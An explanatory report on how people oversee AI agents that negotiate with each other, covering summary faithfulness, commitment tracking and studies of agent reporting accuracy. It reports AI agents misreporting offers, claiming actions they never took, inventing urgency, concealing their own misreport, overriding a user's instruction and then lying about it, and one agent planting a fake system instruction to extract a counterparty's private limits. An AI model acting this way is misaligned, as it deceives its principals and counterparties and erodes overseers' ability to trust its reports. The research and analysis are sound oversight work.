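# Human oversight of AI-to-AI exchanges when principals only read summaries afterward

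## What does a principal see when AI agents deal with each other?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions and exchanges messages on someone's behalf. It is usually built on a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to generate more text). The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, a term from law. When two agents deal with each other, each principal faces a counterparty, meaning the other agent and whoever it acts for. Agents can now bargain over prices, buy things, schedule meetings and divide up work while both principals are busy elsewhere. The principals often get only a short report once the exchange is over.

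Human oversight of an exchange between AI agents means that a person learns what an agent has done, or is about to do, early enough and in enough detail to correct a mistake. A short report may or may not be enough for that. It is one of several records an exchange can leave, and usually the least detailed.

### Where it happens today

Purchasing by large companies is probably the most developed use. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, a press release from June 2026, names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as firms that already use AI agents for supplier deals at scale. People may still negotiate for the suppliers, though, since Pactum, which sells negotiating agents, cites a Walmart finding that 85% of suppliers would rather bargain with a bot than with a person.

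Agents traded with other agents in *Project Swap*, an experiment the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026. Employees in six Anthropic offices sent agents onto a trading floor to swap books for them. Consumers have also started to hand email and travel bookings to assistants such as Meta's Muse, which passed 500,000 users in its first week in September 2026, according to a New York Times story in The Indian Express.

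### From instructions to summary

The principal begins an exchange by writing instructions for the agent, including a mandate that limits the agent's authority. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) built a test in which agents negotiate refunds, bills and second-hand sales for simulated principals, under mandates with two thresholds. If a bicycle seller sets these at $500 and $425, the agent may accept $500 or more without asking, must check with the seller about anything in between, and must never go below $425. The mandate can also name documents that the agent may share only with consent. In 30% of the test's situations, the principal tightens the limit at the third turn, so an agent that remembers only its first instructions can violate the new limit.

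No set of instructions covers everything the principal cares about. Participants in Project Swap talked with an AI model for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Anthropic then compared each agent's ranking of ten books with the participant's own, and the two agreed on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprisingly good for so short a conversation, as Anthropic noted, but the agent still began trading with the wrong preference for roughly four pairs in ten. An agent fills such gaps with guesses, and its principal has an interest in knowing what they were.

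The agents then write to each other, and the full text of their messages is the transcript. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations, some of them with a user available, and had another language model play the user. At each turn an agent could make a proposal with a message attached, accept the current proposal or, if it had a user, consult that user in a private channel. The user could read only the private channel, not the messages between the agents. Even a user who answered questions throughout a negotiation could therefore learn what the counterparty had offered only from the agent.

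A transcript also contains much more than the final terms. MIT researchers and their colleagues held a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and one of the strongest entrants used a trick to gain an advantage. According to MIT Sloan, it sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Some agents revealed their private information. A principal who later learned only the price would not know why it came out that way.

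The software around the agents can also record their messages and actions in a log, which the agents do not compose. At every turn in Liu's test, the agent produces a message in ordinary language and one action in a fixed format, such as "propose", "accept" or "share document". The agent's actions may not match its words. If it writes that it will send a receipt, that statement appears in the transcript, but the log shows whether it sent the receipt. Logs are best suited to engineers and checking programs, and Liu's own checks for breaches of duty run on the log automatically. An ordinary customer would find the log hard to read, even where the provider makes it available.

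The agreement does not have to be a formal document. In the negotiations that Pan and colleagues ran, a deal was made when one agent accepted the other's standing proposal and the user, if there was one, then consented. If the agents attach conditions in prose along the way, those conditions need not be collected in one place. Both sides, and any systems that pay the invoices and ship the goods, will still act on their interpretation of the agreement.

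The summary comes last, and here it means any shortened account of the exchange that reaches the principal. It is a self-report if the agent it describes wrote it, but it may also come from another source, such as a second AI system or a member of staff. At a dinner for technology founders and investors in New York in September 2026, 14 of the guests' agents held a parallel conversation in a chatroom, and the organiser read parts of it aloud. The guests mostly agreed with the positions their agents had taken, The Indian Express reports, but they were agreeing with the parts she had chosen to read. Some exchanges get less of an account than this. In July 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI formed a secret message board, and nobody had asked them to report on it.

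### Before, during or afterwards

A person can oversee an exchange at three times. The earliest is before a deal binds, when the agent brings back a proposed agreement and the principal approves or rejects it. Cognizant, an IT services company, has built demonstrations around this step. In its paper *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), a consumer wants a Christmas trip to Santa Cruz for at most $1,000. Her agents can ask travel companies' agents about prices, but only the arbiter, which is conventional code, can make an offer binding. If a seller's minimum price is below both her private ceiling and the list price, the arbiter sets the price halfway between that minimum and the lower of the other two figures. For example, a minimum of $910, a ceiling of $1,000 and a list price of $1,050 give a price of $955. The consumer sees three offers, and the system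 places a hold on her money only after she approves one.

Approval looks easy in that example partly because a formula set the price, which left little haggling to report. Cognizant chose this design because it believes people do not yet trust agents to negotiate binding prices. When it extended the idea to a hotel booking in *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), it kept a separate approval by the consumer. Where agents bargain in open conversation, the person who approves may know much less. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, every deal needed the user's consent, but users saw none of the messages between the agents. Early approval lets the principal refuse easily, but it does not by itself give the principal anything better than a summary to go on.

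Live monitoring means someone follows the messages as they pass and can interrupt. Examples are scarce. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded belongings on employees' behalf in four markets. Two of these were visible on the company's messaging system, but nobody could intervene.

After-the-fact review begins only when the exchange has ended. By then the goods may have shipped and the confidential figure may have been disclosed, and the principal can only cancel, complain or do better next time. This kind of review can still make sense because the other two kinds of oversight require human attention, which agents use up quickly.

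Pactum says that its agents run up to 10,000 supplier negotiations at once and that the fastest closed in 87 seconds. These are the vendor's own claims, but even a fraction of that volume would overwhelm a purchasing department. At one minute per deal, reading 10,000 summaries alone, without the transcripts, would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Few of these deals got human attention before. Fortune (2021) described Pactum's market as the "long tail" of supplier contracts, each worth too little to occupy a large company's negotiators. One of Pactum's founders estimated that the average Fortune 500 company has $240 million tied up in inefficient deals of this sort. For a contract that nobody would otherwise have renegotiated, a one-line summary is an improvement, because previously there was no negotiation to oversee.

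Anthropic's figures about its own staff are consistent with this, although they concern agents' work in general and come from a company that sells agents and uses them unusually heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some had built tools that show what their agents are doing, so they can read less. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reported that 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, came from agents waiting on human input. In Liu's test, a question to the principal uses one turn out of ten. Outside a test, the agent has to wait as long as the principal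 takes to answer, and a counterparty that can deal with a faster rival may not wait.

Competition could make this worse. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues that present institutions assume oversight at human speed, and that some will become agent-only where agents outcompete people on speed or cost. That forecast may be wrong, but the incentive is clear, because a company that reads every message before it agrees to anything loses much of the benefit of using agents.

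A principal can let small deals through and keep approval for large or unusual ones, as a mandate with an ask-first range does. Where to draw that line remains unsettled. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* relays Financial Times reporting from October 2026 that Anthropic is considering how often agents should turn to their users during a negotiation, and whether agents should carry digitally signed documents that verify the users' instructions.

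### An invented example

The following case is invented. It is deliberately ordinary, and nobody in it lies.

A company needs parts and tells its agent to pay no more than $45 a unit. The agent negotiates with a supplier's agent over 40 messages and also hears from a rival supplier. By the end, the transcript contains the following:

| Matter | What the agents wrote |
|---|---|
| First order | 500 units at $41, a total of $20,500, for delivery by 15 March |
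| Repeat order | Another 500 units at the same price on 15 September, unless the buyer cancels by 17 July |
| Rebate | The supplier will return 4% of the first order ($820) if the buyer pays within 10 days |
| Price ceiling | The buyer's agent tells the supplier's agent that its limit is $45 |
| Rival offer | The buyer's agent declines 500 units at $39 for delivery in April |

The buyer, who has seen none of this, then receives a one-sentence report from its own agent: "Agreed 500 units at $41, about 9% below our $45 ceiling, delivery by 15 March."

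Every word of that is true, but the buyer will still think the company has committed to spending $20,500, when it will owe twice as much if nobody cancels by 17 July. The company can also lose the $820 by paying its bills at the usual pace. The rival's offer would have saved $1,000 on the first order, and the buyer might have wanted to decide whether that was worth a later delivery.

The harm from the disclosed ceiling is harder to determine. Liu wrote a counterparty that offers exactly the limit it has heard and then refuses to move. A simple rule-based agent that revealed its limit to this counterparty in one sentence lost everything it would otherwise have gained above that limit. Liu concedes that this counterparty is harsher than present AI ones, which often fail to use such information, and in the invented case the supplier settled for $41 despite having heard the ceiling. But the supplier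 now knows the most the buyer will pay, and the buyer is unaware of the disclosure.

Can a summary be wrong when every statement in it is right, and what would this one have needed to include? How often do agents' reports omit or misstate such details, and is carelessness the cause? The missing terms are presumably all in the log, if the software recorded every message and nobody has altered the file since, but how could the buyer verify that? Would a second AI reading the 40 messages for the buyer, or a colleague reviewing the deal, notice the July date? If nobody does, must the buyer pay for 500 more parts in September, and what could it have arranged before the agents' first message to keep that question from arising?

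## What must a summary of a negotiation contain to be faithful?

In the invented case, everything in the report to the buyer was true, but the buyer still misunderstood what the company owed. A useful summary therefore has to meet three requirements. Support means that the record backs every statement in the summary. Fair emphasis means that the choice, order and wording of those statements do not lead a sensible reader to believe something false. Completeness means that the summary includes everything in the record that would change what the principal does next.

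A summary of a negotiation is faithful if its claims are supported and its emphasis is fair. A faithful summary can contain very little. "Our agents agreed on an order for parts, and the terms are in the attached file" misleads nobody, but a buyer who reads only that sentence has nothing to act on. A principal therefore needs a summary that is complete as well as faithful. A complete summary can still be unfaithful. If an agent wrote a page about packaging and put the repeat order in the last line, it would have left nothing out, yet many buyers would miss the order.

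### How true sentences mislead

The philosopher H. P. Grice used the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers, "I have to work." Barb has not said that she will miss the party, but Alan will understand that she will. Grice argued that listeners work out implicatures by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, that is, trying to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the conversation requires. If Barb does have to work but plans to go to the party anyway, her answer is true but misleads Alan.

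The buyer makes the same assumption about its agent. It expects the agent to mention a second order if there was one, so it takes "Agreed 500 units" to mean 500 units and no more. The price comparison is also misleading. At $41, the buyer pays about 9% less than its ceiling but about 5% more than the $39 that the rival supplier asked. Because the agent chose to compare the price with the ceiling, the deal looks like a success, though it may not be one.

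Grice's best-known example is a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the candidate is weak at philosophy, because they know what a reference normally covers and notice the gap. The buyer doesn't know what the 40 messages covered, so it can't notice that anything is missing from the summary.

Speakers can also cancel an implicature. "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do, but not if the speaker adds "indeed, all do". If the buyer's agent had added "other terms apply", the buyer would no longer have believed the deal was a single simple order, but it still wouldn't have known about 17 July.

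According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of Grice's theory object that the reasoning by which a listener gets from "some athletes smoke" to "not all athletes smoke" would lead just as well to "it is not the case that several athletes smoke", which almost nobody takes the sentence to mean. So the theory does not reliably predict what readers will conclude from a text. A company checking whether its summaries have fair emphasis would do better to ask a few readers what they think the company now owes and compare their answers with the transcript.

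Another objection is that assuming cooperation can be naive, because people in a conversation often have opposed goals. This applies less to an agent's report to its own principal than to the messages between the negotiating agents. If the supplier's agent hints that costs have risen and the buyer's agent reports this as fact, it presents a bargaining tactic as information. The report should attribute the claim to the supplier.

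Grice was also writing about what speakers mean, and it is debatable whether a language model means anything. I don't think oversight requires settling this, or at least the buyer doesn't need an answer, because the buyer draws the same false conclusion whether the omission was deliberate or careless.

Pan and colleagues drew on Grice to define misreporting in their negotiation experiments. An agent misreports if it omits an important alternative or tells its user something inconsistent with the agents' exchange, such as reporting an offer of $52 when the counterparty offered $48. By that definition, the buyer's agent misreported when it left out the rival's offer, as long as a choice between a lower price and an earlier delivery counts as important.

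### Statements that the record does not back

The source must support every statement in a faithful summary, and a statement can fail this requirement in two ways. Summarization researchers call unsupported content a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not contain. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare each of 500 BBC news articles with five one-sentence summaries, four by software and one by a journalist. One article named Sadiq Khan as a likely rival in an election and Boris Johnson as the current mayor, but a program's summary referred to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination.

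In the supplier case, "delivery by 15 April" would be an intrinsic error, because the supplier promised March and April comes from the rival's offer. "With a one-year warranty" would be an extrinsic error, because the agents never discussed a warranty. A reviewer can disprove the April date by pointing to one message, but has to read all 40 messages to confirm that the warranty never came up.

The annotators found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of the programs' summaries, though this is weak evidence about today's models. About 77% of the journalists' summaries also contained something that was not in the article, mostly because the writers added background knowledge such as the year of an election. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions if they were true. A summary of a negotiation needs a stricter rule, because the reader uses it to find out what the parties said. If the agent adds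 from general knowledge that this supplier usually ships early, the buyer may think the supplier promised to. The agent can still include background knowledge if it labels it as such.

### How software scores a summary

One common test checks whether the source entails each sentence of the summary, meaning that the sentence must be true if the source is. A classifier reads a passage from the source and a sentence from the summary, then estimates the probability that the passage entails the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier attempts worked poorly because the classifiers were trained on pairs of single sentences but used on whole documents. Its method splits both texts into sentences, scores the pairs and combines the scores. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

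Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores had a rank correlation of 0.431 with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, stayed below 0.2. But entailment is easy to game. A document always entails its own first sentence, so a program that copies that sentence gets a perfect score. An agent could do equally well by reporting only that "the agents discussed an order for parts".

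Summaries of conversations are harder to test than summaries of news articles because speakers rely on what others have just said. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites a finding that 74% of samples in QMSum, a collection of meeting summaries, contained inconsistent facts. Suppose the supplier's agent asks, "Same again in September?" and the buyer's agent replies, "Fine, unless we cancel by 17 July." Neither message alone entails a full description of the repeat order, so a test that compares sentences in pairs may reject an accurate summary. The test could also accept an inaccurate one. If the supplier offers free shipping in message 12 and takes it back in message 20, the test may still find support for free shipping in message 12.

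Question-answering tests can measure a summary's completeness as well as its support in the source. *QuestEval* (2021) describes a method that measures both. Software first writes questions from the summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The share that match is the precision, *P*, which measures support. The software then writes questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them. The share it answers is the recall, *R*, which measures completeness. The final score, F1, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

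Suppose we draw four questions from the supplier transcript: what the supplier will deliver, what the buyer will pay, whether more orders follow, and whether early payment earns anything. The one-sentence report answers only the first two. Everything in it matches the transcript, so *P* is 1, but it answers half the questions, so *R* is 0.5. F1 is therefore about 0.67, a respectable score even though the report could cost the buyer thousands of dollars.

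QuestEval also weights the questions from the source, so a summary loses more for failing to answer a heavily weighted one (*QFS-Composer*, 2026). If the question about further orders counted four times as much as each of the others, recall would fall to 2/7 and F1 to about 0.44. The cancellation date is the most important date in the deal for the buyer, but a question about it may get a low weight, because the weights reflect relevance to the text and the date takes up only one message in 40.

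Question-answering tests can also fail to show whether the source supports a summary. Maynez and colleagues tried one version and found that its scores had almost no correlation with human judgement (0.044). One reason is that a false summary can produce questions with correct answers. If an agent falsely reports that it cancelled a repeat order of 500 units, the software may generate a question about the size of the order, find 500 in both texts and record a match. QuestEval's developers report that its combined score agreed much better with human judgement, but any such test still depends on using the right questions, which for a negotiation mostly concern what each side now owes the other.

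### The parts of a commitment

Computer scientists worked out how to represent such obligations long before language models could negotiate. Munindar Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, described a commitment as having four parts: a debtor, the creditor it owes, the condition the debtor must bring about, and a context group, such as a marketplace, whose rules apply and which settles disputes. Whether the debtor has done its part depends on the facts, not on either side's opinion.

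Singh listed six operations on commitments. A debtor can create one, discharge it by doing what it promised, or cancel it if the rules allow. A creditor can release the debtor. The parties can also delegate a commitment to a new debtor or assign it to a new creditor. If the supplier assigned its claim for payment to a bank, the buyer would owe the same amount to the bank instead, so a summary would need to name the creditor as well as the amount for the bill to be paid correctly.

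Later work made the "if" in a promise explicit. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent): if the antecedent comes true, the debtor owes the creditor the consequent. The terms in the supplier case then look like this on the day of the deal:

| Debtor | Creditor | If this happens | The debtor owes | In the one-sentence report? |
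|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Buyer | No further condition | 500 units by 15 March | Yes |
| Buyer | Supplier | The supplier delivers | $20,500 | Yes |
| Buyer | Supplier | 17 July passes and the buyer has not cancelled | Purchase of another 500 units on 15 September for $20,500 | No |
| Supplier | Buyer | The buyer pays for the first order within 10 days | $820 back | No |

The report conveys two of four commitments. Giving the supplier's promise to ship in September its own row would make it two of five, so the fraction depends partly on how one divides up the deal. It matters more whether the report shows who owes what to whom. Telang and colleagues point out that a merchant who commits to providing a coffee for $9 has not committed the customer to buying it. A buyer who reads that the supplier "will provide another 500 units at $41 in September" might well think the purchase is optional,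 when the buyer is obligated to make it.

The summary should also list the September order separately. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) treats each purchase in a series as a distinct commitment whose item and price stay fixed for as long as the commitment exists. If the parties changed the September price to $43, the March order would be unaffected, and "500 units at $41" would be correct only for March.

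### Offered, accepted, conditional and withdrawn terms

A commitment's status can change without any change to its wording. In the life cycle that Telang and colleagues set out, a commitment is conditional until its antecedent comes true. It then becomes detached, meaning that the debtor owes the consequent outright. The commitment is satisfied if the consequent comes about, and it expires if the antecedent can no longer come true. A conditional commitment terminates if the debtor cancels it or the creditor releases the debtor, but a debtor that cancels a detached commitment violates it. The parties can suspend a commitment and reactivate it later.

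The buyer can cancel the repeat order by email on 16 July and owe nothing, because the order is still conditional. By 18 July it has become unconditional, and the same email would be a breach. Singh held that the clauses for revoking a commitment are as important as the conditions for satisfying it, and a summary that mentioned the repeat order without the July date would leave out such a clause.

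Offers need particular care because not everyone uses the word in the same way. *Tosca* (2017) gives an example in which a merchant's quote already creates a commitment. If the customer pays within ten units of time, the merchant must ship within five more; otherwise the commitment expires. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for language-model agents in which a request creates no obligation until the other agent accepts it. If the rival supplier had given a firm quote and the buyer's agent had left it unanswered, the buyer could still accept it, but if the rival had only suggested a price, the buyer would have nothing to accept.

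Nguyen and colleagues also number the versions of each proposal. An acceptance is valid only for the version it names, and a revision takes effect only when both agents have agreed to it. Agents that negotiate in ordinary prose have no version numbers, so one agent may write "agreed" about the terms in message 30 just as the other revises them in message 31. The two principals could then receive summaries of different deals.

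Each status leads to its own mistake if the summary drops it:

| Status | Example | What the buyer may do wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | A rival quotes $39 | Budget for a price that nobody has promised |
| Accepted | The supplier will deliver by 15 March | Order the same parts elsewhere if the deal looks unfinished |
| Conditional | The supplier returns $820 after early payment | Count on the $820 and pay on day 30 |
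| Withdrawn | The supplier offers free shipping, then retracts it | Refuse to pay a valid shipping charge |

Language models themselves mix up live and withdrawn promises. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, built 1,440 scripted episodes in which an assistant in a team chat promises a colleague to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room once an agenda is final. Someone may then cancel the request before the condition is met. In runs without instructions about who could cancel, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, still carried out the promise in 69% of cases where the colleague it had promised cancelled directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then did the task anyway a few turns later.

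The researchers then gave the models extra information to find out what was missing. Reminding a model whom it had made the promise to did not fix the error, and made it more frequent in three of four models. A status line recording the release reduced it. When the models kept their own ledger of commitments, the error disappeared in four of five. These tests measured what assistants did in a chat, not how they summarised a negotiation. Still, an agent that loses track of a cancellation within a few turns could easily report the cancelled term as still in force, and the principal could not catch the mistake from a list of terms that omitted their status.

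Larger models tended to make the opposite error. Without instructions about who could cancel a promise, gpt-6.1-sol never carried one out after a valid cancellation, but it dropped one in 83% of runs when an unauthorised peer told it to. Wei and colleagues treat a second-hand report of a cancellation as evidence to check with the person concerned, because the report cancels nothing by itself. A summary that includes "the minimum order no longer applies" should therefore identify who waived it. If the buyer's agent only inferred the waiver, the supplier may still insist on the minimum.

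### What an omission costs

Some omissions are harmless and others are expensive, and a count of missing terms does not separate them. One way to do so is to ask how much worse off the principal is for having acted on the summary. Let *T* be the transcript and *S* the summary, and let *V*(*a*, *T*) be the value to the principal of taking action *a*, judged by everything in the transcript. Then:

Cost of *S* = *V*(best action given *T*, *T*) − *V*(action taken on *S*, *T*)

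The loss from a summary is how much worse the principal's resulting action is than the best available one, with both judged against the transcript. If they were judged against the summary, a principal who acted sensibly on false information would appear to have lost nothing. The loss is zero when the summary leads the principal to an action as good as the best one, and it is never negative. Decision theorists call this kind of gap regret.

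Suppose the buyer does not need a second batch of parts and could resell it for only $12,000. If the buyer knows what the transcript says, it cancels the repeat order by 17 July and pays nothing for it. A buyer who knows only the summary doesn't cancel, so it pays $20,500 in September and recovers $12,000. The summary therefore costs the buyer $8,500, assuming the buyer is legally required to pay for an order it never heard about. If the buyer also pays for the first order too late to get the rebate, the cost rises to $9,320, less whatever it gains by keeping its money longer.

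The same omission would cost nothing to a buyer that needs the second batch and still finds $41 a good price, because that buyer would leave the order alone even if it knew it could cancel. In practice, a buyer may not know in advance whether it will need the parts. If there is an 80% chance that it will, and it will find out before 17 July, the omission has an expected cost of 20% of $8,500, or $1,700, because the buyer would cancel only if it didn't need the parts.

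The calculation has to start from the moment the summary arrives. By 18 July the buyer can no longer cancel without a breach, so even a perfect summary might not change its decision, and the formula would then give a cost of zero for leaving the clause out. The buyer would still have lost the money, so a late summary can be as costly as an incomplete one.

A summary can be unfaithful even if its cost is low. If the agent wrongly reported a deadline of 1 July, the buyer would cancel in time and lose nothing. The buyer would also need the transcript to work out the cost, so the formula is mainly useful to someone who designs or tests summaries and can compare them with the transcript. Some values, such as the harm from the disclosed ceiling, are hard to put in dollars. A complete summary should still include the disclosure, because the buyer could respond to it, for instance by inviting more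 bids next time.

The formula also leaves out the time it takes to read. Someone who reads and understands the whole transcript has a cost of zero by definition, which would always make the transcript the best summary. A fair comparison adds the cost of the reader's attention, and on that basis the buyer's agent made a poor saving. It could have written:

> I agreed to buy 500 units at $41 each ($20,500), with delivery by 15 March. Unless we cancel by 17 July, we also owe $20,500 for another 500 on 15 September. If we pay for the first order within 10 days, we get $820 back. I turned down a rival's offer of 500 units at $39 each for April delivery. The supplier knows our ceiling is $45.

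This takes 58 words instead of 15, or perhaps ten more seconds of reading. Across the 10,000 simultaneous negotiations that Pactum advertises, that would add up to nearly 28 hours, but preventing even one loss of $8,500 would justify the extra time.

### Complete for what purpose?

The longer version contains everything a buyer needs to decide what to do about this deal, but it leaves out details that others may want later. The accounts department needs to know when the 10 days begin. The company's next negotiator would like to know when the supplier stopped lowering its price, and whether the buyer's agent revealed its ceiling before or after that.

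A short summary of a negotiation can't answer every question that might come up later. Suppose the answers could depend on 30 independent yes-or-no facts. Those facts can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or just over a billion, but a summary with room for ten of them can take only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms. On average, about a million different negotiations would share each summary, and nobody could tell from the summary which of them had taken place. Better writing helps only where some facts are predictable from others. For example, "on our standard terms" can stand for 20 clauses if the reader already knows the terms and the agents changed none of them.

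A summary can therefore be complete only for a purpose, and someone has to choose that purpose. One approach, query-focused summarisation, the field to which QFS-Composer belongs, lets the reader choose by building the summary around their question. This works well for an accounts clerk who wants the payment terms, but less well for the buyer, who has no reason to ask when a repeat order can be cancelled if they have never heard of it.

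When a principal doesn't know what to ask, a reasonable default is to include whatever the principal can still act on. This includes every commitment still in force, along with who owes it, its condition, its deadline and any right to cancel. It also includes important alternatives the agent turned down and private information it gave away. The summary can usually leave out terms that were offered and later withdrawn, unless someone might still rely on them.

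Even this default fails for questions that nobody foresaw. If the parts start cracking in October, an engineer may want to know whether the supplier's agent ever mentioned a change of material. A good summary written in the spring could have left that out because it wouldn't have affected what the buyer did at the time. The engineer would then have to go back to the transcript.

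## How accurately do agents report to the people they represent?

Agents' reports often contain errors, but measured rates range from about 1% to nearly 50%, depending on the model and on what the researchers counted as an error. Most of the evidence comes from two settings that resemble the parts buyer's. In one, agents report to a user during a negotiation. In the other, coding agents report to a developer after finishing a task that involves no counterparty.

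### Reports made while a deal is still open

Pan and colleagues had eight language models play seven bargaining games. Most were about money, such as the price of a used car, and two were about dividing goods such as camping supplies. Each model played each game 100 times with a user on one side and 100 times without, so the agent had someone to report to in 5,600 of the 11,200 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played the user. Only the user knew what each outcome was worth, so the agent had to ask.

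In 13% of the runs with a user, the agent misreported at least once. In 3.3% it claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as sending a counteroffer, and in 2.5% it invented urgency to pressure the user. One agent said it would finalise a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no clock. Altogether, 14.3% of these runs contained some misconduct towards the user. These percentages are shares of negotiations, so an agent that consulted its user four times and got one report wrong counts the same as one that got all four wrong.

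The rate varied enormously between models:

| Model | Runs with misreporting | Change in payout when a user took part |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0% | +19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.1% | +1.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 14.9% | +15.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.6% | +16.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 4.9% | +17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6% | +16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.9% | +13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3% | +9.6% |

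Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 44% of the runs with misreporting, while the other seven models misreported in about 8% of their runs on average. The overall figure of 13% therefore depends on which models were tested, and a principal whose agent runs on one of them would do better to look at that model's row.

In one of the errors, the agent realized that it had misreported an offer but did not admit this to its user. Two players were dividing three books, two hats and a ball, and the counterparty offered the user both hats and nothing else. The agent told its user that the offer was both hats and the ball, and the user said to accept. As it accepted, the agent worked out in its private reasoning that it had misdescribed the offer. Its next message to the user claimed that it had agreed to a deal that included the ball, and that "the system" was now asking it to confirm a different one. The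 test's software attached the real terms to every request for consent, so the user saw that the ball was missing and refused.

In another run, a user told its agent to counter at $42 and to accept $43 only if the counterparty refused. The agent accepted $43 without making the counteroffer, then told the user that the counterparty had "held firm at $43". The price in the attached terms was correct, so the user consented. Attaching the final terms to a report can expose a wrong price but not a false account of how the agents agreed on it. The user here lost at most a dollar, but a buyer who believes that a supplier has refused to go lower may stop asking for a lower price.

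### Good deals and bad reports

Parties with a user earned 13.7% more on average than parties without one. Misreporting does not explain the difference, since its correlation with an agent's payout was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Agents therefore gained nothing by misleading their users, and a user could not take a good price as a sign that the report was accurate. The table gives rougher evidence of this, as Claude Haiku 4.5 had both the worst reporting and the largest gain in payout.

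To find out what a user contributes, Pan and colleagues replaced the active user with a passive one, who stated its preferences at the start and afterwards replied only "I'll leave it to you", even when the agent asked for consent to the final deal. The gain in payout vanished (−0.3%), but 8.6% of the runs still contained misconduct towards the user. A user who gave real guidance at the start and then went passive got about half the gain (7.0%) and nearly the same rate of misconduct (8.8%). These passive users are the closest in the experiment to a principal who delegates a task and reads about it later. They heard fewer falsehoods than active users, perhaps because the agents had less to discuss with them.

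Much of the misconduct seems to arise when the agent asks the user to consent to a deal. In a follow-up with four of the models, Pan and colleagues dropped that step, so a deal became final as soon as an agent accepted it. Misconduct towards the user fell from 13.4% of runs to 4.3%. The simplest explanation is that the agent no longer had to report the whole deal to the user, which left it one fewer report to get wrong. Letting the user read the messages between the agents made no difference to the agents' conduct (misconduct in 13.9% of runs), although the user could now catch a false report by comparing it with the transcript.

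Agents with a user also committed misconduct towards counterparties more often, in 5.5% of runs compared with 2.6% without a user. Longer negotiations explain only about a third of the rise. Most of the misconduct consisted of false statements about the state of the bargaining. One agent said that the counterparty had raised its offer by $1,000, when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. Agents also presented flexible preferences as fixed limits in 17.4% of runs with a user, compared with 2.9% without one. One user described its target as "not a hard minimum", but its agent told the counterparty that the target was non-negotiable. Pan and colleagues treat this as a bargaining tactic and exclude it from the misconduct figures. It still matters for reporting, because the other side's principal may receive a summary that accurately repeats a false statement.

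### How far to trust the 13%

An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced all of these counts. To check it, one of the researchers labelled 229 turns from 20 negotiations by hand. Against those labels, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.90 for single turns and 0.84 for whole negotiations. These are good scores; the three other models the researchers tried scored between 0.16 and 0.46 on single turns. But the score pools six kinds of misconduct, so it doesn't show how well the judge recognises misreporting. The judge also comes from the same family as the two models with the lowest rates. AI judges sometimes favour their own family's output, and a check on 20 negotiations is too small to rule that out.

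The judge was told to decide only whether misreporting had occurred, not how serious it was, so the 13% includes both harmless slips and errors that could have changed the deal. The users were also simulated, but this probably matters less than it might seem. When Pan and colleagues repeated two of the games with three different models as the user, misreporting stayed between 12% and 16%.

A bigger limitation is that the games were simple. In most of them the agents had to agree on a single number, and none allowed extra terms such as a repeat order, a rebate or a cancellation date, so the agents had no such terms to leave out of their reports. The supplier's deal had all three, and a study of similar deals might well find more misreporting by omission.

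### Reports written when the work is done

Coding agents offer better evidence on timing, because a developer gives the agent a task, goes away and returns to a message about what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agent's final message with the session's log in 5,851 such sessions, which real developers recorded in their own projects. The logs held 355,942 actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.

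Their main measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

On average, a report left out 90.6% of the agent's actions and referred to about one in eleven. The researchers also had a language model list the types of action that each report implied, and compared the list with the log. The average F1 was 0.20. They base their statement that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log from the report on this score, but the only reader in this test was a language model.

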